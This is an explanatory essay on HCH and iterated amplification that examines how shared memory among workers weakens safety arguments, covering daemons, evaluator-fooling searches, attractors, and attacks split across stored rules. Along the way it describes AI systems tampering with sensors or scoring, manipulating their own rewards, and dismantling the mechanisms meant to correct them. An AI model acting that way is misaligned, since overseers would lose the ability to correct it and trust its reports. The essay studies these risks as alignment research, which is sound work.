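An isolated tree can already carry out very large computations that none of its workers understands. Forbidding shared memory would not by itself rule out computations that pursue aims nobody chose, because the workers could keep the state of such a computation in their questions or reconstruct it when needed. Whether any of the tree's computations would pursue such aims is a separate question.

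Pointers or a shared store remove a ceiling. If questions have polynomial length, they take the tree from EXP to all of R.

Pointers also reduce the resources that large computations need, by avoiding repeated work and making the tree shallower. In the EXP proof, each question about a step leads to questions about the step before it, so a program that runs for about a million steps needs about a million levels. With pointers, a worker can ask one sub-worker to run the first half of the program and return a pointer to the resulting tape, then give that pointer to another sub-worker to run the second half. If each sub-worker splits its half the same way, the tree reaches single steps in 20 levels.

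Iterated amplification adds about one level per round of training, so this could in principle reduce the number of rounds from a million to 20. But by the last round, the distilled model would have to do in one go what takes half a million separate steps, and many programs may have no such shortcut.

### Real machines

No physical computer can carry out an exponential number of steps once the problem is reasonably long. One commenter on Hubinger's post used this to object to the case for safety. The commenter argued that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, but HCH and similar proposals would in their ideal form, so nobody can build a system that matches the ideal. The existing safety arguments are about the ideal, so on this view they do not show that the systems people train would be safe.

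Other commenters questioned the first premise, because complexity classes describe how the work grows as problems get longer. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, even though the general problem is probably outside P. The same person cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

Hubinger accepted the main point of the objection, that arguments about a perfectly trained model do not necessarily carry over to real ones, but he did not think this was necessarily bad news. He thought it meant that researchers would need to find guarantees that still hold when training is imperfect. He regarded the proofs as something like analogies that help to show how powerful each proposal is in theory. That is a sensible way to read them, but the objection still applies until somebody finds those guarantees.

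Experiments with small models show how far a trained system can be from the ideal. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3.18 million weights to work out who wins from positions on a 4 × 4 Go board. The model examined each line of play in a separate context. It reproduced the correct search in full for 91.8% of new positions similar to those in training, compared with 73.4% for a model that kept everything in one context. When the researchers trained the models on shorter searches and tested them on longer ones, the figures fell to 38.5% with separate contexts and 1.0% with a single context. Separate contexts helped a great deal, but the model still made a mistake in most of the longer searches.

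Memory matters more when resources are limited. Suppose a group has a thousand worker steps to find out what one cell contains partway through a long addition. Isolated workers who ask every sub-question can get eight steps into the program. With a cache they can get 31 steps in, and with a shared store they can get a thousand.

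## The argument that such a tree could host unaligned optimization

A tree as a whole might run a program that searches for outcomes nobody in charge would accept, even if every worker in it is honest and sensible. The argument for this is spread across posts and comment threads, the main ones from 2018, and rests on four premises.

Premise 1: Workers with a shared store can run any computation.

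Premise 2: Some computations that help with hard questions are optimizers for goals no worker chose, or contain such optimizers.

Premise 3: Workers who follow local instructions would not recognise one of these optimizers.

Premise 4: Something in the way the tree operates leads workers to write one, keep it and run it.

Conclusion: Honest workers may together carry out unaligned optimization.

An optimizer can be harmless. A program that finds the cheapest delivery route is an optimizer, but somebody chose the criterion it optimizes and can change it.

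### Capacity alone

Premise 1 is true of ideal workers, who can imitate a universal machine and so run any program in the store. But it only establishes what they could do. A laptop can run any virus, but it works normally until one gets onto the disk. Similarly, workers who know the rules of a universal machine and start with a blank tape will not produce a scheming planner.

A harmful optimizer also wouldn't appear in the store by chance. Suppose the shortest one takes 1,000 bits to write down, or about 125 typed characters, which is surely an underestimate. If workers filled the store with random bits, the chance of finding that program at any given place would be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹. Other programs might do as much harm, but random text would still almost never contain one that worked. Some process has to select the program, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4.

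Real workers also make mistakes. If each gets one step in 10,000 wrong, a program that needs a million steps will go wrong about a hundred times. A delicate planner would probably break down, but so would a useful program of the same length. Developers who want the tree to be useful will therefore have workers check one another, and if those checks make useful programs run reliably, they will do the same for harmful ones.

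Isolated workers already have much of this capacity, and a shared store mainly makes it cheaper to use.

### Useful programs with other goals

A program that helps with a hard question could also contain an optimizer for some other goal, because tests can show that the program does its job but not that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky's 2018 critique illustrates this general problem with training on tests, using the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to run a candidate program and count its moves, but much harder to find out whether it also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals.

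In Christiano's version of the argument, training optimizes a system only for a particular job, but is liable to produce one that itself optimizes for something else. A planner with almost any goal would do well on the tests if good scores helped it reach that goal. People in these discussions call an optimizer that arises this way a "daemon".

Christiano has described how a daemon, meaning an unaligned optimizer, might get into a tree. Workers may need a theory of some part of the world that none of them can understand, and may settle for a set of mechanical calculations that predicts well. Nobody knows why the calculations work, and one possible reason is that they include a daemon.

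This argument assumes that hard questions require programs nobody understands. Christiano hoped to avoid such programs by starting with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combining them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimization, and repeating the process. If this works for enough hard questions, premise 2 may be true of some computations but not of any the tree needs.

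It is hard to say in general how many questions could be handled this way. The commenter who raised the problem of "wide" state thought that the easy cases would tend to be the safe ones. For example, people understand the simplex algorithm well enough not to worry about what it is optimizing. The worrying searches have too much state to hand to a newcomer. A designer would also most want a shared store for these searches, so premise 2 is most plausible where memory is most useful.

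### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky mainly questioned whether the workers could notice unaligned optimization. He had pressed Christiano to say what a big group of small agents would look like before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, without anyone understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps appropriate.

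The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The replies are in good Chinese, although the person understands none of it. Searle used the story to argue that the room doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, and he uses the story to show that the person inside has no way to express their own taste when the room orders food.

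He argues that the same is true of good intentions. If good people operate the parts of a Turing machine and nobody sees the whole, their goodness does not carry over to what the machine does. Giving them discretion doesn't help much. If worker B in the adding example could refuse to change a 1 to a 0 whenever that seemed wrong, B would still need to know whether the number was a bus fare or a drug dose, and B sees only one digit.

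Yudkowsky turned this into a challenge about workers who start out knowing arithmetic, are clever enough to learn algebra by the end of the day, and then disappear. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization without simply operating a Turing machine that runs a much smarter AI.

Hessian-free optimization is a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. A network with a million weights has a table of a trillion of these numbers, called the Hessian, and the method gets much of the benefit of the table without writing it out. Yudkowsky admitted that the example was slightly obsolete, but he chose it because it has no simple everyday metaphor. Acceleration can serve as a metaphor for second derivatives, but he did not think any metaphor would let someone without calculus use the full method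 in an engineering design.

If the group did invent the method, only the group as a whole would understand it, so no worker could tell whether the group was using it for good or evil. Zhu's workers, who find a speed from a distance without knowing that they are doing so, are in the same position, although Zhu presents this as an advantage of shared memory.

This argument has a gap, however. Worker B doesn't know that the two instructions add one to a number, but the person who wrote them did. If every procedure comes from a worker who knows its purpose, it may not matter that the people carrying it out don't. Premise 3 is dangerous only when nobody at any level knows a program's purpose, for example because workers found the program by trial and error.

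Together, the workers might also recognise what none of them could alone. A daemon has to work out how to subvert the system, and Christiano hoped that many workers could examine those calculations piece by piece. Yudkowsky's argument shows that well-meaning workers don't guarantee an aligned tree, but it doesn't rule out that they could produce one.

### What Christiano granted

Christiano agreed, as Yudkowsky had expected, that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He replied that his argument had never been that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He wrote that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures in a system, and that his plan was to combine agents without creating those pressures.

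This moves the dispute to premise 4. A computer built from well-meaning clerks is only a problem if something pushes it towards running the wrong program. Yudkowsky suggested this could happen if the group effectively runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps the candidates that score best, varies them and tries again. If the score is the workers' approval and the search is much smarter than the workers, he would expect the search to end up hacking them, because they "are not secure systems".

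Christiano agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimization, and that if they do, "then we're back to square one". Amplification works only if it can make the system more capable without such optimization. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which intuitions differed and running experiments.

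The commenter who worried about wide state was not satisfied. If workers faithfully carry out a tree search, their own values hardly matter, and the result depends on whether tree search was the right method and whether the rule for scoring positions is good. The commenter felt that this only shifted the problem to whoever decides how to combine the pieces, and that choosing well looked as hard as the original problem of aligning an AI.

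So the argument needs a source of optimization pressure. Christiano's writings suggest three: a search, a series of innocent questions, and competition among the things workers pass on.

### Searches that fool the people checking them

People sometimes solve a problem with a flash of insight that they can't break into steps. Christiano suggested that a tree could replace the insight with brute-force search. Some workers would generate an enormous number of proposals, perhaps by sampling what a human might suggest, and others would evaluate each one. He pointed out that this introduces powerful optimization. The search keeps whatever the evaluators accept, and they may accept a proposal because it is good or because it misleads them.

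An example with invented numbers shows why hard questions are worse. Suppose one proposal in a billion is an attack, meaning that evaluators will accept it whatever its merits. They also accept every real solution, reject everything else, and stop at the first proposal they accept.

| Share of proposals that are real solutions | Share that are attacks | Chance that the search ends with an attack |
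|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | One in a billion | About one in a million |
| One in a billion | One in a billion | 50% |
| One in a trillion | One in a billion | 99.9% |

The evaluators are equally good in every row, but they have to go through more proposals when the question is harder. To reduce the risk in the last row to about one in a thousand, they would have to be a million times harder to fool.

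Christiano thought this might be possible. The process that evaluates a proposal can be much larger than the search that produced it, with a whole tree of workers assigned to each proposal. He also thought that evaluating a daemon should require only easier searches, like those the daemon itself runs to understand the world. If so, each search could rely on evaluations easier than itself, and the argument would not be circular. The commenter replied that it would be safer not to start with brute force, because a more selective search could screen for safety along the way and encounter fewer dangerous proposals. Christiano granted that his approach only reduced the problem of finding a good solution to that of securely recognising one.

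Another writer on HCH was somewhat reassured that people have written very few texts that radically change their readers' goals. Workers who stick to ordinary human thinking should therefore rarely come across one, which would be a good reason to avoid enormous mechanical searches. But a commenter pointed out that a rival outside the tree could run such a search and send in a question that looks innocent.

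A shared store adds to the danger in two ways. It saves workers from repeating earlier steps, so the same number of workers can search much further. Also, when an evaluator accepts a bad program, the program may go into a common library, where workers who never saw the evaluation use it because somebody else has already approved it. Without a store, the evaluator's mistake would mislead its parent, but other branches would carry out their own searches.

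A program that can write to the persistent store can also leave data for its later runs, even when those runs belong to different questions. An optimizer could then pursue a plan over thousands of questions, with each run looking harmless on its own.

### Harmless questions that add up

Unaligned optimization can arise from ordinary questions. In Christiano's example, a worker first asks, "What does the user want?" and a sub-worker returns some description of the user's values. The worker then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?"

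A thoughtful assistant might ask either question, but whoever answers the second is no longer trying to help the user. They are looking for whatever scores highest according to a description of the user. That description may be wrong, and their instructions don't tell them to check it.

Suppose the user asks for help planning a week, and the description says that they want to finish a report and see their family. The plan that best fits this description cancels a dental appointment that the description doesn't mention. It also leaves no time to ask the user about it, because answering questions takes time away from the report. A corrigible assistant would have asked, but the second question left out the requirement to be corrigible, even though nobody decided to drop it.

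Zhu gives a similar example from business. The operator wants YouTube to earn more, so one group of workers proposes getting more views. A second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, finds that it can raise the figure by counting every view three times. Each group does its own job competently, but the result doesn't help the operator.

Christiano conceded most on this point. He wrote that the person in the tree would clearly need to do more than be sensible. They would have to understand which kinds of optimization make a system incorrigible and avoid the steps that lead there. He thought an existing human might manage this by being paranoid enough, but realistically he expected it to go well only because he expected progress on the theory.

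One possible defence is to word the second question more carefully. The worker could ask what the user would probably want done, given a rough description that may be wrong, and what to check with the user first. A person who answers that question with ordinary common sense is unlikely to do much damage. But workers have to include the caution every time they split the question further, and the shorter the questions are, the more tempting it is to leave it out. The answers also get more dangerous as the tree gets better at finding the "best" behavior.

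In weak HCH, the worker who asks both questions has a chance to notice how they fit together. With a shared store, there may be no such worker. One worker might write an entry on what the user wants, and much later a worker in another branch might find it and ask for the plan that best satisfies it. The first worker may have had doubts that it left out of the entry, and the user may have changed their mind since. Because the entry stays in the store, later workers can end up treating a rough guess as a fixed target.

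### Entries that workers keep copying

Christiano's third worry was that some patterns spread through a group better than others, and that under this selection pressure they may become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists", which pursue outcomes of their own and resist correction.

In a shared store, this could begin with small differences in how often workers copy things. Suppose that workers copy a typical entry 1.0 times per round, so that it just replaces itself. One kind of entry is slightly catchier, and they copy it 1.1 times. The difference is hardly noticeable in any one round, but after 50 rounds the catchier kind has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, relative to the others. If it started as one entry in a thousand, its share of the store grows like this:

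| Rounds | Growth relative to other entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 11 | 1% |
| 50 | 117 | 11% |
| 75 | 1,272 | 56% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 93% |

Workers might copy an entry more often because it is true and useful, or because it is short, sounds confident, or agrees with what they already think. Frequent copying spreads the entry in the same way whatever the reason.

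A store of catchy entries can pursue a goal only if the entries affect what workers do. Suppose the tree uses a stored procedure to choose which research projects to continue. One worker adds a line favouring projects that use the same procedure, reasonably expecting their results to be easier to compare. Those projects are then continued more often, and their workers bring the procedure to new ones. Soon the tree is choosing projects partly by whether they help the procedure spread, although nobody in charge chose that standard and no worker meant to introduce it.

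Getting from there to a powerful planner would take much more. A growth factor of 117 is only about 7 bits of selection, enough to single out one entry from a little over a hundred. Growth by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which matches the odds against the coin-tossed program, would take more than 7,000 rounds at the same rate. Selection also can't favour an entry that nobody has written. But workers are intelligent people who rewrite, combine and improve the entries they find, so they could reach an elaborate procedure in far fewer rounds than selection among random variations would need.

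Christiano thought this problem was probably solvable by applying reliability and security amplification to groups as well as individuals. He was less confident about the analysis, which he called "pretty complicated and confusing to me".

### Attractors

Patterns can also sustain themselves in a tree without a store. A forum post about HCH calls them attractors, meaning a small subset of all possible messages where a person who receives one message from the subset produces another from it. For instance, very sad text might reliably lead people to write more very sad text. An attractor can be good, as when careful answers encourage more careful answers.

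Questions travel down the tree and answers travel up. This complicates the definition, because an answer depends on the question and on other answers as well as on the one that carries the pattern. For answers, the post therefore uses "probable" attractors, which keep themselves going with high probability. A pattern with a 90% chance of surviving each level has a 35% chance of surviving ten. It can last forever only if its chance of breaking falls quickly from level to level. For example, if that chance is 1/4 at the first level, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the pattern has a 50% chance of never breaking.

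The most durable attractors are self-repairing, so if a message drifts slightly from the pattern, the next person's natural reaction brings it back. The post argues that a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would be a terrible attractor, because any small copying error would ruin it. Better attractors should look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11". This makes the brainwashing in cousin_it's answer less worrying than something like flattery or a comfortable habit of thought.

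Attractors can arise without an adversary or a deliberate search, because human nature already creates pressure toward them. But the main effect predicted in the post is worse answers. A worker stuck on a philosophical question might ask many copies of itself for arguments that could change its mind, and get back whatever arguments that kind of mind finds most compelling. One commenter thought this was a smaller problem than incompetence, since HCH is a giant bureaucracy and people are bad at running those.

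Another commenter questioned whether any of this counts against HCH in particular. A reliable enough imitation of human researchers should find any solution they could plausibly find, and if the imitation would end up in a bad attractor, so would the researchers.

The post's author replied that a tree differs importantly from ordinary human thought because everyone in it has the same psychology and can pass far less information to each other than a person can pass to their future self. The commenter answered that a tree could imitate a group of different people, such as a community of safety researchers, and that longer work periods would leave more time to study earlier results. Both suggestions would help, though a large group can also share habits.

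A shared store would ease the bottleneck, because workers could leave each other long explanations instead of brief answers. But it would also remove a limit on how attractors spread. In an isolated tree, a pattern has to survive every retelling on its way to a distant branch. With a store, someone in that branch can read the original wording. If each reader has a 90% chance of being taken in, the chance for someone ten levels away rises from 35% to 90%. Good explanations would also spread more easily, so whether the store helps overall depends on whether workers find good explanations or attractors easier to recognise.

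### Whether HCH has to be good

A later comment by Christiano implies that the argument for iterated amplification depends on HCH being good, though it could give the impression that none of this matters to his plans any more. In 2023, OpenAI announced a team, co-led by Jan Leike, to work on aligning AI much smarter than humans. In the forum discussion of the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, Christiano said that the safety argument for Leike's approach "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH". He was contrasting it with the argument for iterated amplification.

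Leike's approach was recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of more capable ones, and the evaluations become the training signal. Christiano wrote that its safety rests instead on claims about "offense-defense" between teams of weak agents and strong agents. Leike wasn't entirely sure what Christiano meant, but in his own account, the question is whether a smart AI could get something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a motivated human with an equally smart AI to help. The evaluators only have to catch the problems, not agree with what an enormous tree of humans would conclude.

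Christiano was more cautious than Leike about judging an AI's actions by their results. He preferred to evaluate proposed actions before anyone carried them out, which he called process-based supervision. An AI trained this way may be less capable, because its overseers may not know everything it knows about the consequences. If people judge by results instead, an AI that takes control of the sensors or the scoring may eventually get the highest scores. He did not think either problem was large yet.

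He also thought it unlikely that iterated amplification would scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He attributed much of the difficulty to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate by checking the steps. This is close to premise 3, because every step can look acceptable while the whole argument is wrong. But he saw little sign that such arguments were a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than people.

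A commenter in the same discussion searched two forums for arguments that HCH would be good and found few. The commenter asked why a tree of humans should be a good target when human reasoning is so unreliable, even among professional philosophers. Under the four-premise argument, the tree could go wrong even if each worker reasons well, which makes that question harder to answer.

By then Christiano was working on a different problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after various actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may know this, and the problem is how to get it to report what it knows.

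Christiano hoped to train AI systems to propose actions that people like, and to use such reports when the model understands something its overseers don't. Training would then aim for the approval of well-informed people rather than the answers an enormous tree would give. An optimizer hidden in HCH would not affect such a system unless the overseers used a similar tree of assistants to decide what to approve.

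## What memory does to the arguments for safety

The case for trusting a tree of workers combines several arguments, each of which depends at some step on the workers being isolated. One is an induction from good answers at the bottom of the tree to a good answer at the top. Others concern workers who fail at random, inputs that could subvert a worker, and training a model to behave as well as the tree did. Shared memory weakens a different premise in each argument.

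### Induction up the tree

For a tree without memory, the argument from the bottom up has two premises:

- A worker who gets a good question and asks no sub-questions gives a good answer.
- A worker who gets a good question and good sub-answers gives a good answer.

A good answer here is an honest attempt to help that won't mislead or subvert the parent. In the multiplication example, workers 4, 5 and 6 ask no questions, so the first premise covers them. Workers 2 and 3 then have only good inputs, so the second premise covers them, and then worker 1. The same reasoning applies all the way up any tree that finishes, however tall, provided good workers also ask good questions on the way down.

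The second premise is plausible because a worker sees only the question and the sub-answers. With a store, it also sees entries from elsewhere. The obvious repair is to order the workers' steps by time instead of height. The first worker to write found the store empty, so its entry is good. Each later entry is good if its author had a good question, good sub-answers and good entries.

This repair requires more of the workers than it seems to. Suppose worker 2 asks worker 5 for 3 × 5019 to the nearest thousand. Worker 5 returns 15,000 and also saves it under the label "3 × 5019". Later, a worker in another branch needs the exact product, finds the entry, and uses a figure that is 57 too low. Worker 5 did what Ought describes as its job, which is to return whatever is most helpful to its parent. Ought wrote that description for a tree in which a worker affects others only through its parent,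 so it doesn't cover other workers who read what was saved.

Ought could change the description to cover whoever reads the entry, but worker 5 doesn't know who that will be. Worker 5 could add "rounded to the nearest thousand", which would help this reader, but another might need to know whether anyone had checked the figure or whether 5019 was itself an estimate. Worker 5 also can't aim to help the person who asked the tree the original question, because it never saw that question.

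Mutable entries cause a further problem. Suppose the store contains the exact figure, 15,057, and worker 2 checks it. Before worker 2 multiplies it by 100, someone in another branch replaces it with 15,000 because several workers there want round numbers. Worker 2 reads the entry again and returns 1,500,000, which is wrong by 5,700. Everyone acted reasonably on what they could see. Someone tracing the mistake down the tree would find that worker 5 answered correctly and worker 2 multiplied correctly, and couldn't tell what went wrong unless the store kept old versions.

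For the induction to work again, good workers with a good store must also leave behind a good store, meaning one that wouldn't lead any worker astray, whichever parts it read and for whatever purpose. Christiano accepted a similar strengthening of the induction from one trained model to the next after a critic pointed out that a model might be "nice" only because it was weak. He agreed that an aligned model must also judge its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the model after that. The critic thought this version of the induction was valid but much less intuitive, and the same is true of a version that includes a store.

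Corrigibility may not remove the need for such strictness. Christiano argues informally that corrigible workers notice and correct mistakes, but they do this partly by checking with the person they are trying to help. In an isolated tree, worker 5 can return a question, such as whether the figure has to be exact. The worker who wrote a stored entry is usually gone by the time a reader doubts it. Christiano's version of strong HCH handles this better than Zhu's, because an entry could include a pointer to its author, and the reader could then ask whether 15,000 was exact.

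### Workers who fail at random

Even a well-meaning worker may occasionally act badly. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million, he might have an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Combining workers increases the risk of failure if the result depends on all of them. If a group relies on ten decisions, and each has a 1% chance of being bad, at least one is bad almost 10% of the time. Reliability amplification is meant to combine agents that sometimes fail at random into a group that fails less often.

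Computer engineers have long had a simple way to do this. Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed a machine with three identical modules and a voting circuit that outputs whatever the majority of them say. If each module fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* = 1%, this is about 0.03%, so three workers who vote are over thirty times as reliable as one.

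Now suppose all three workers consult the same stored entry. The entry is corrupt 0.5% of the time, and when it is, it misleads everyone who reads it. The vote is then wrong with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0003, or about 0.53%.

| Workers voting | Chance of a wrong result if they are independent | Chance if they share the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.501% |

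When all the workers use the shared entry, adding more workers cannot bring the risk below 0.5%. Reducing it further requires making the entry more reliable or having some workers do without it.

Even without shared memory, the workers in HCH aren't fully independent, because each one is the same Hugh, with the same education and blind spots. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that combining three identical agents achieves nothing. But Hugh's blind spots stay fairly constant, so developers can study them. Shared memory adds new causes of joint failure, which may change from day to day.

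Voting is also harder for workers than for circuits. Each module in Lyons and Vanderkulk's machine outputs one of two values, so three modules always produce a majority. Their calculation also assumes that the voting circuit doesn't fail. Three workers may give three different good answers to an open-ended question. In Christiano's version, three agents talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The group picks at random from the proposals with the most votes. If only one agent is bad, the result depends on whether the other two are better than chance at recognising good proposals. If 99 answers in 100 are good but the agents who gave them can't agree, the group may have no way to pick out the bad one.

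Tasks with several steps need some shared memory. Suppose the group adopts agent A's first move, which is part of a plan that only A knows. If A then fails, agents B and C can't continue the plan. Christiano concluded that the agents have to be able to agree on a common version of the plan, so that any of them could take over. If they write the plan down, it becomes a small shared memory that protects the group against losing A, but a mistake in it now affects all three agents.

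Ought also suspected that memory could make a tree more reliable. It said the persistent workspaces in its system, where people can go back and correct an answer, seemed related to reliability amplification, and asked whether anyone could make the relation more precise.

The size of the tree also matters. Christiano thought reliability amplification was probably possible because a large group of sufficiently corrigible agents is very unlikely to contain more than one bad member. If each of 1,000 copies goes wrong on one day in a million, the chance that at least one goes wrong on a given day is about one in 1,000, and the chance that two or more do is about one in two million. So at least 999 copies will almost always be good, enough to outvote a bad one.

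Christiano guessed that one such tree, which contains 1.1 billion working days, could get from no calculus to general relativity. If one day in a million were bad, the tree would have about 1,100 bad days. In an isolated tree, they would be scattered over many branches, and each group could deal with its own. But if every worker can write unchecked to a page that everybody reads, a single bad day could affect the whole tree. In Christiano's example of successful amplification, a group goes wrong on only one day in a billion. Even if every worker were that reliable, the tree would have about a two in three chance of at least one bad day.

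### Inputs that subvert every copy

Christiano calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. For example, a clever argument might convince a worker to sabotage the group. Voting can't correct this kind of failure because it isn't random, and the same argument would convince every copy of that worker. Security amplification is meant to combine agents that some inputs can subvert into a group that is harder to subvert.

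Christiano's hope is that a group can break a complicated input into pieces that are too simple to contain an attack. To say what "simple" means, he imagines picking questions at random by a mixture of methods. Some of the time he would type a random string, and some of the time he would ask about an event in his life. Half of the time, he would pick another random question and take one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that this process produces the question *Q*, its complexity is

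*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

Complexity is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A question with a one in 1,000 chance of coming up has about 10 bits of complexity, and one with a one in a million chance has about 20.

Let *k*₀ be the complexity of questions too simple to split further, and *k*ᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If *k*₀ is less than *k*ᴬ, and splitting always produces simpler pieces, the group can keep splitting an input until no piece is complex enough to be an attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Christiano hoped to repeat the process with groups made of groups, until no feasible input was an attack.

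A sub-question has to be simpler than its parent for this to work. Suppose that every question has *N* sub-questions. Because the random process spends half its time taking sub-questions from other random questions, a sub-question *Q*′ satisfies

µ(*Q*′) ≥ (µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*,

where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to *Q*′. So *Q*′ is simpler than its actual parent if the parent makes up less than 1/(2*N*) of the total in the brackets.

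In other words, someone who sees only the sub-question shouldn't be able to guess the parent with much confidence. "When did this happen?" is a good sub-question by this standard, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, or many other events. If *N* is 16, the threshold is 1/32, so each sub-question has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. Christiano was sure that this was not ultimately the right definition, and he expected that people could find a better one.

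He also estimated how complex an attack would have to be. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would write about two million a year. He thought that if they were trying to write attacks, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so it should be possible to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack that works on a careful overseer, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those two numbers attacks would start to appear.

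These limits are very tight. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders calculated that they allow between two and seven arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Saunders also noted that the limit must cover the answers to a worker's sub-questions as well as the question it receives.

With a store, it has to cover entries too. If a worker gets the question *Q*′ and reads an entry *s*, the complexity of its whole input is

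*k*(*Q*′, *s*) = *k*(*Q*′) − log µ(*s* | *Q*′),

where µ(*s* | *Q*′) is the chance that a worker with that question would ordinarily come across that entry.

This formula makes any long entry look dangerous, because every particular page of text is improbable. Christiano's second version of the measure avoids this problem. It scores a whole method of producing inputs by how much more likely than usual the method makes any particular input. Entries that come from ordinary work add nothing, but picking one entry out of 1,000 candidates for its effect on readers adds about 10 bits.

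Suppose a sub-question is 5 bits simpler than its parent, and the worker who gets it then reads an entry of this kind. The worker's whole input is now 5 bits more complex than the parent question. Every sub-question in the tree may still be simpler than the one above it, but this no longer guarantees that workers only see simple inputs. The entry reached the worker through shared memory instead of from the parent question, and nobody had broken it down first.

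Persistent memory lets this selection accumulate. An attacker can try out entries on today's workers, keep the most effective ones, and improve them each day. Choosing the best of 1,000 on each of seven days amounts to about 70 bits of selection. Adding the roughly 27 bits that correspond to Christiano's 10⁸ questions gives about 97, close to the 100 bits that correspond to 10³⁰.

### Attacks in pieces

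A length limit has to apply to everything that one worker sees before it is replaced, rather than to each message or entry, because workers can read more than one. Suppose each entry is limited to two words from the 10,000-word vocabulary. There are then 10⁸ possible entries, which is the number Christiano felt safe with. But a worker who reads four entries and remembers them all has seen one of 10³² possible combinations, which is more than the number he felt unsafe with.

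An agent may fail even before it has seen every piece. Christiano gives the example of an agent that fails whenever it sees, or merely thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Showing it the phrase one letter at a time wouldn't help, because after reading "not playing so" it might guess the rest and fail.

Christiano suggested defending against this by dividing the text among many workers and having them behave somewhat randomly, so that an attacker would find it hard to steer any of them into producing one particular unusual phrase. The phrase would still occasionally appear by chance in a large enough computation, but he thought reliability amplification could deal with such rare failures. This defence depends on the tree not retaining the phrase after each occurrence. If one worker writes it in a persistent store that others routinely read, encountering it is no longer rare for them.

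Other attacks never come together in any one worker's head. Suppose that a company uses a tree to manage its records, and that these three rules are in the store:

- Requests with a green tag don't need a second check.
- Requests from the nightly import get a green tag.
- The nightly import may include deletions.

Each of the three rules could be sensible on its own, and different workers may apply them without anyone reading all three. Together, the rules let the nightly import delete records without a second check. If two of them were already there, an attacker who wanted this result could add the third. No worker has been persuaded of anything or has stopped cooperating, so an estimate of how complex an attack on one person must be does not apply here.

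Two workers in an isolated tree could also end up with rules that combine badly. But task-specific instructions can only reach them through the workers above, so at least one common ancestor is responsible for both branches and has some chance to compare what it sends to each. Workers who find the rules in a shared store may have no common ancestor that ever handled those rules.

Once an attack succeeds, the store also helps it spread. Saunders warns that the first corrupted worker can try to pass the attack on to others, and that such a worker becomes more likely as the number of copies grows. The store lets that worker directly reach every worker who reads from it.

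### Training a model to use a store

A store also makes distillation harder. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, the fast model should be only slightly less competent than the agent it imitates, and honest if that agent was honest.

Without a store, the model has to learn which answer *A* goes with each question *Q*. With one, the answer also depends on the contents of the store, *S*, and the model has to learn what to write as well as what to answer:

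(*Q*, *S*) → (*A*, *S*′).

Even a store with 20 yes-or-no entries can be in more than a million states. Most entries won't matter for most questions, but the model has to learn which ones do.

The contents of the store will also drift away from what the model saw in training. The model is trained on a store written by the overseer and copies of the previous model, but in use it reads entries written by copies of itself. Suppose each entry has an independent 1% chance of differing from what the overseer would have written. Without memory, earlier mistakes don't affect later questions. With a store, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 entries differs. The model then has to act on a combination of entries that may never have come up in training, which could make further mistakes more likely.

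Christiano has discussed the general problem of models that encounter unfamiliar data. If the data change, developers can keep retraining the model on the new data until it settles down. He thought the harder cases were those where even a few errors are too many. For example, a model might respond to the change by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it.

Each retrained model writes different entries to the store, which changes the data again, so the process may never settle. The store also adds many possible triggers for a rare but serious failure. A model that fails only when two particular entries are both present will pass any test that doesn't include both.

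The developers may also use the model to help judge its own training. Christiano considered merging the whole series of models into one that does this, because it seemed more practical than training each model separately. He warned that the merged model could settle into a state in which it manipulates its own rewards, and the manipulated rewards encourage more manipulation. One way to avoid this is to sometimes use an older version of the model as the judge. But if the old and new versions share a store, the judge will read what the new model wrote, so the developers would have to restore an old copy of the store too.

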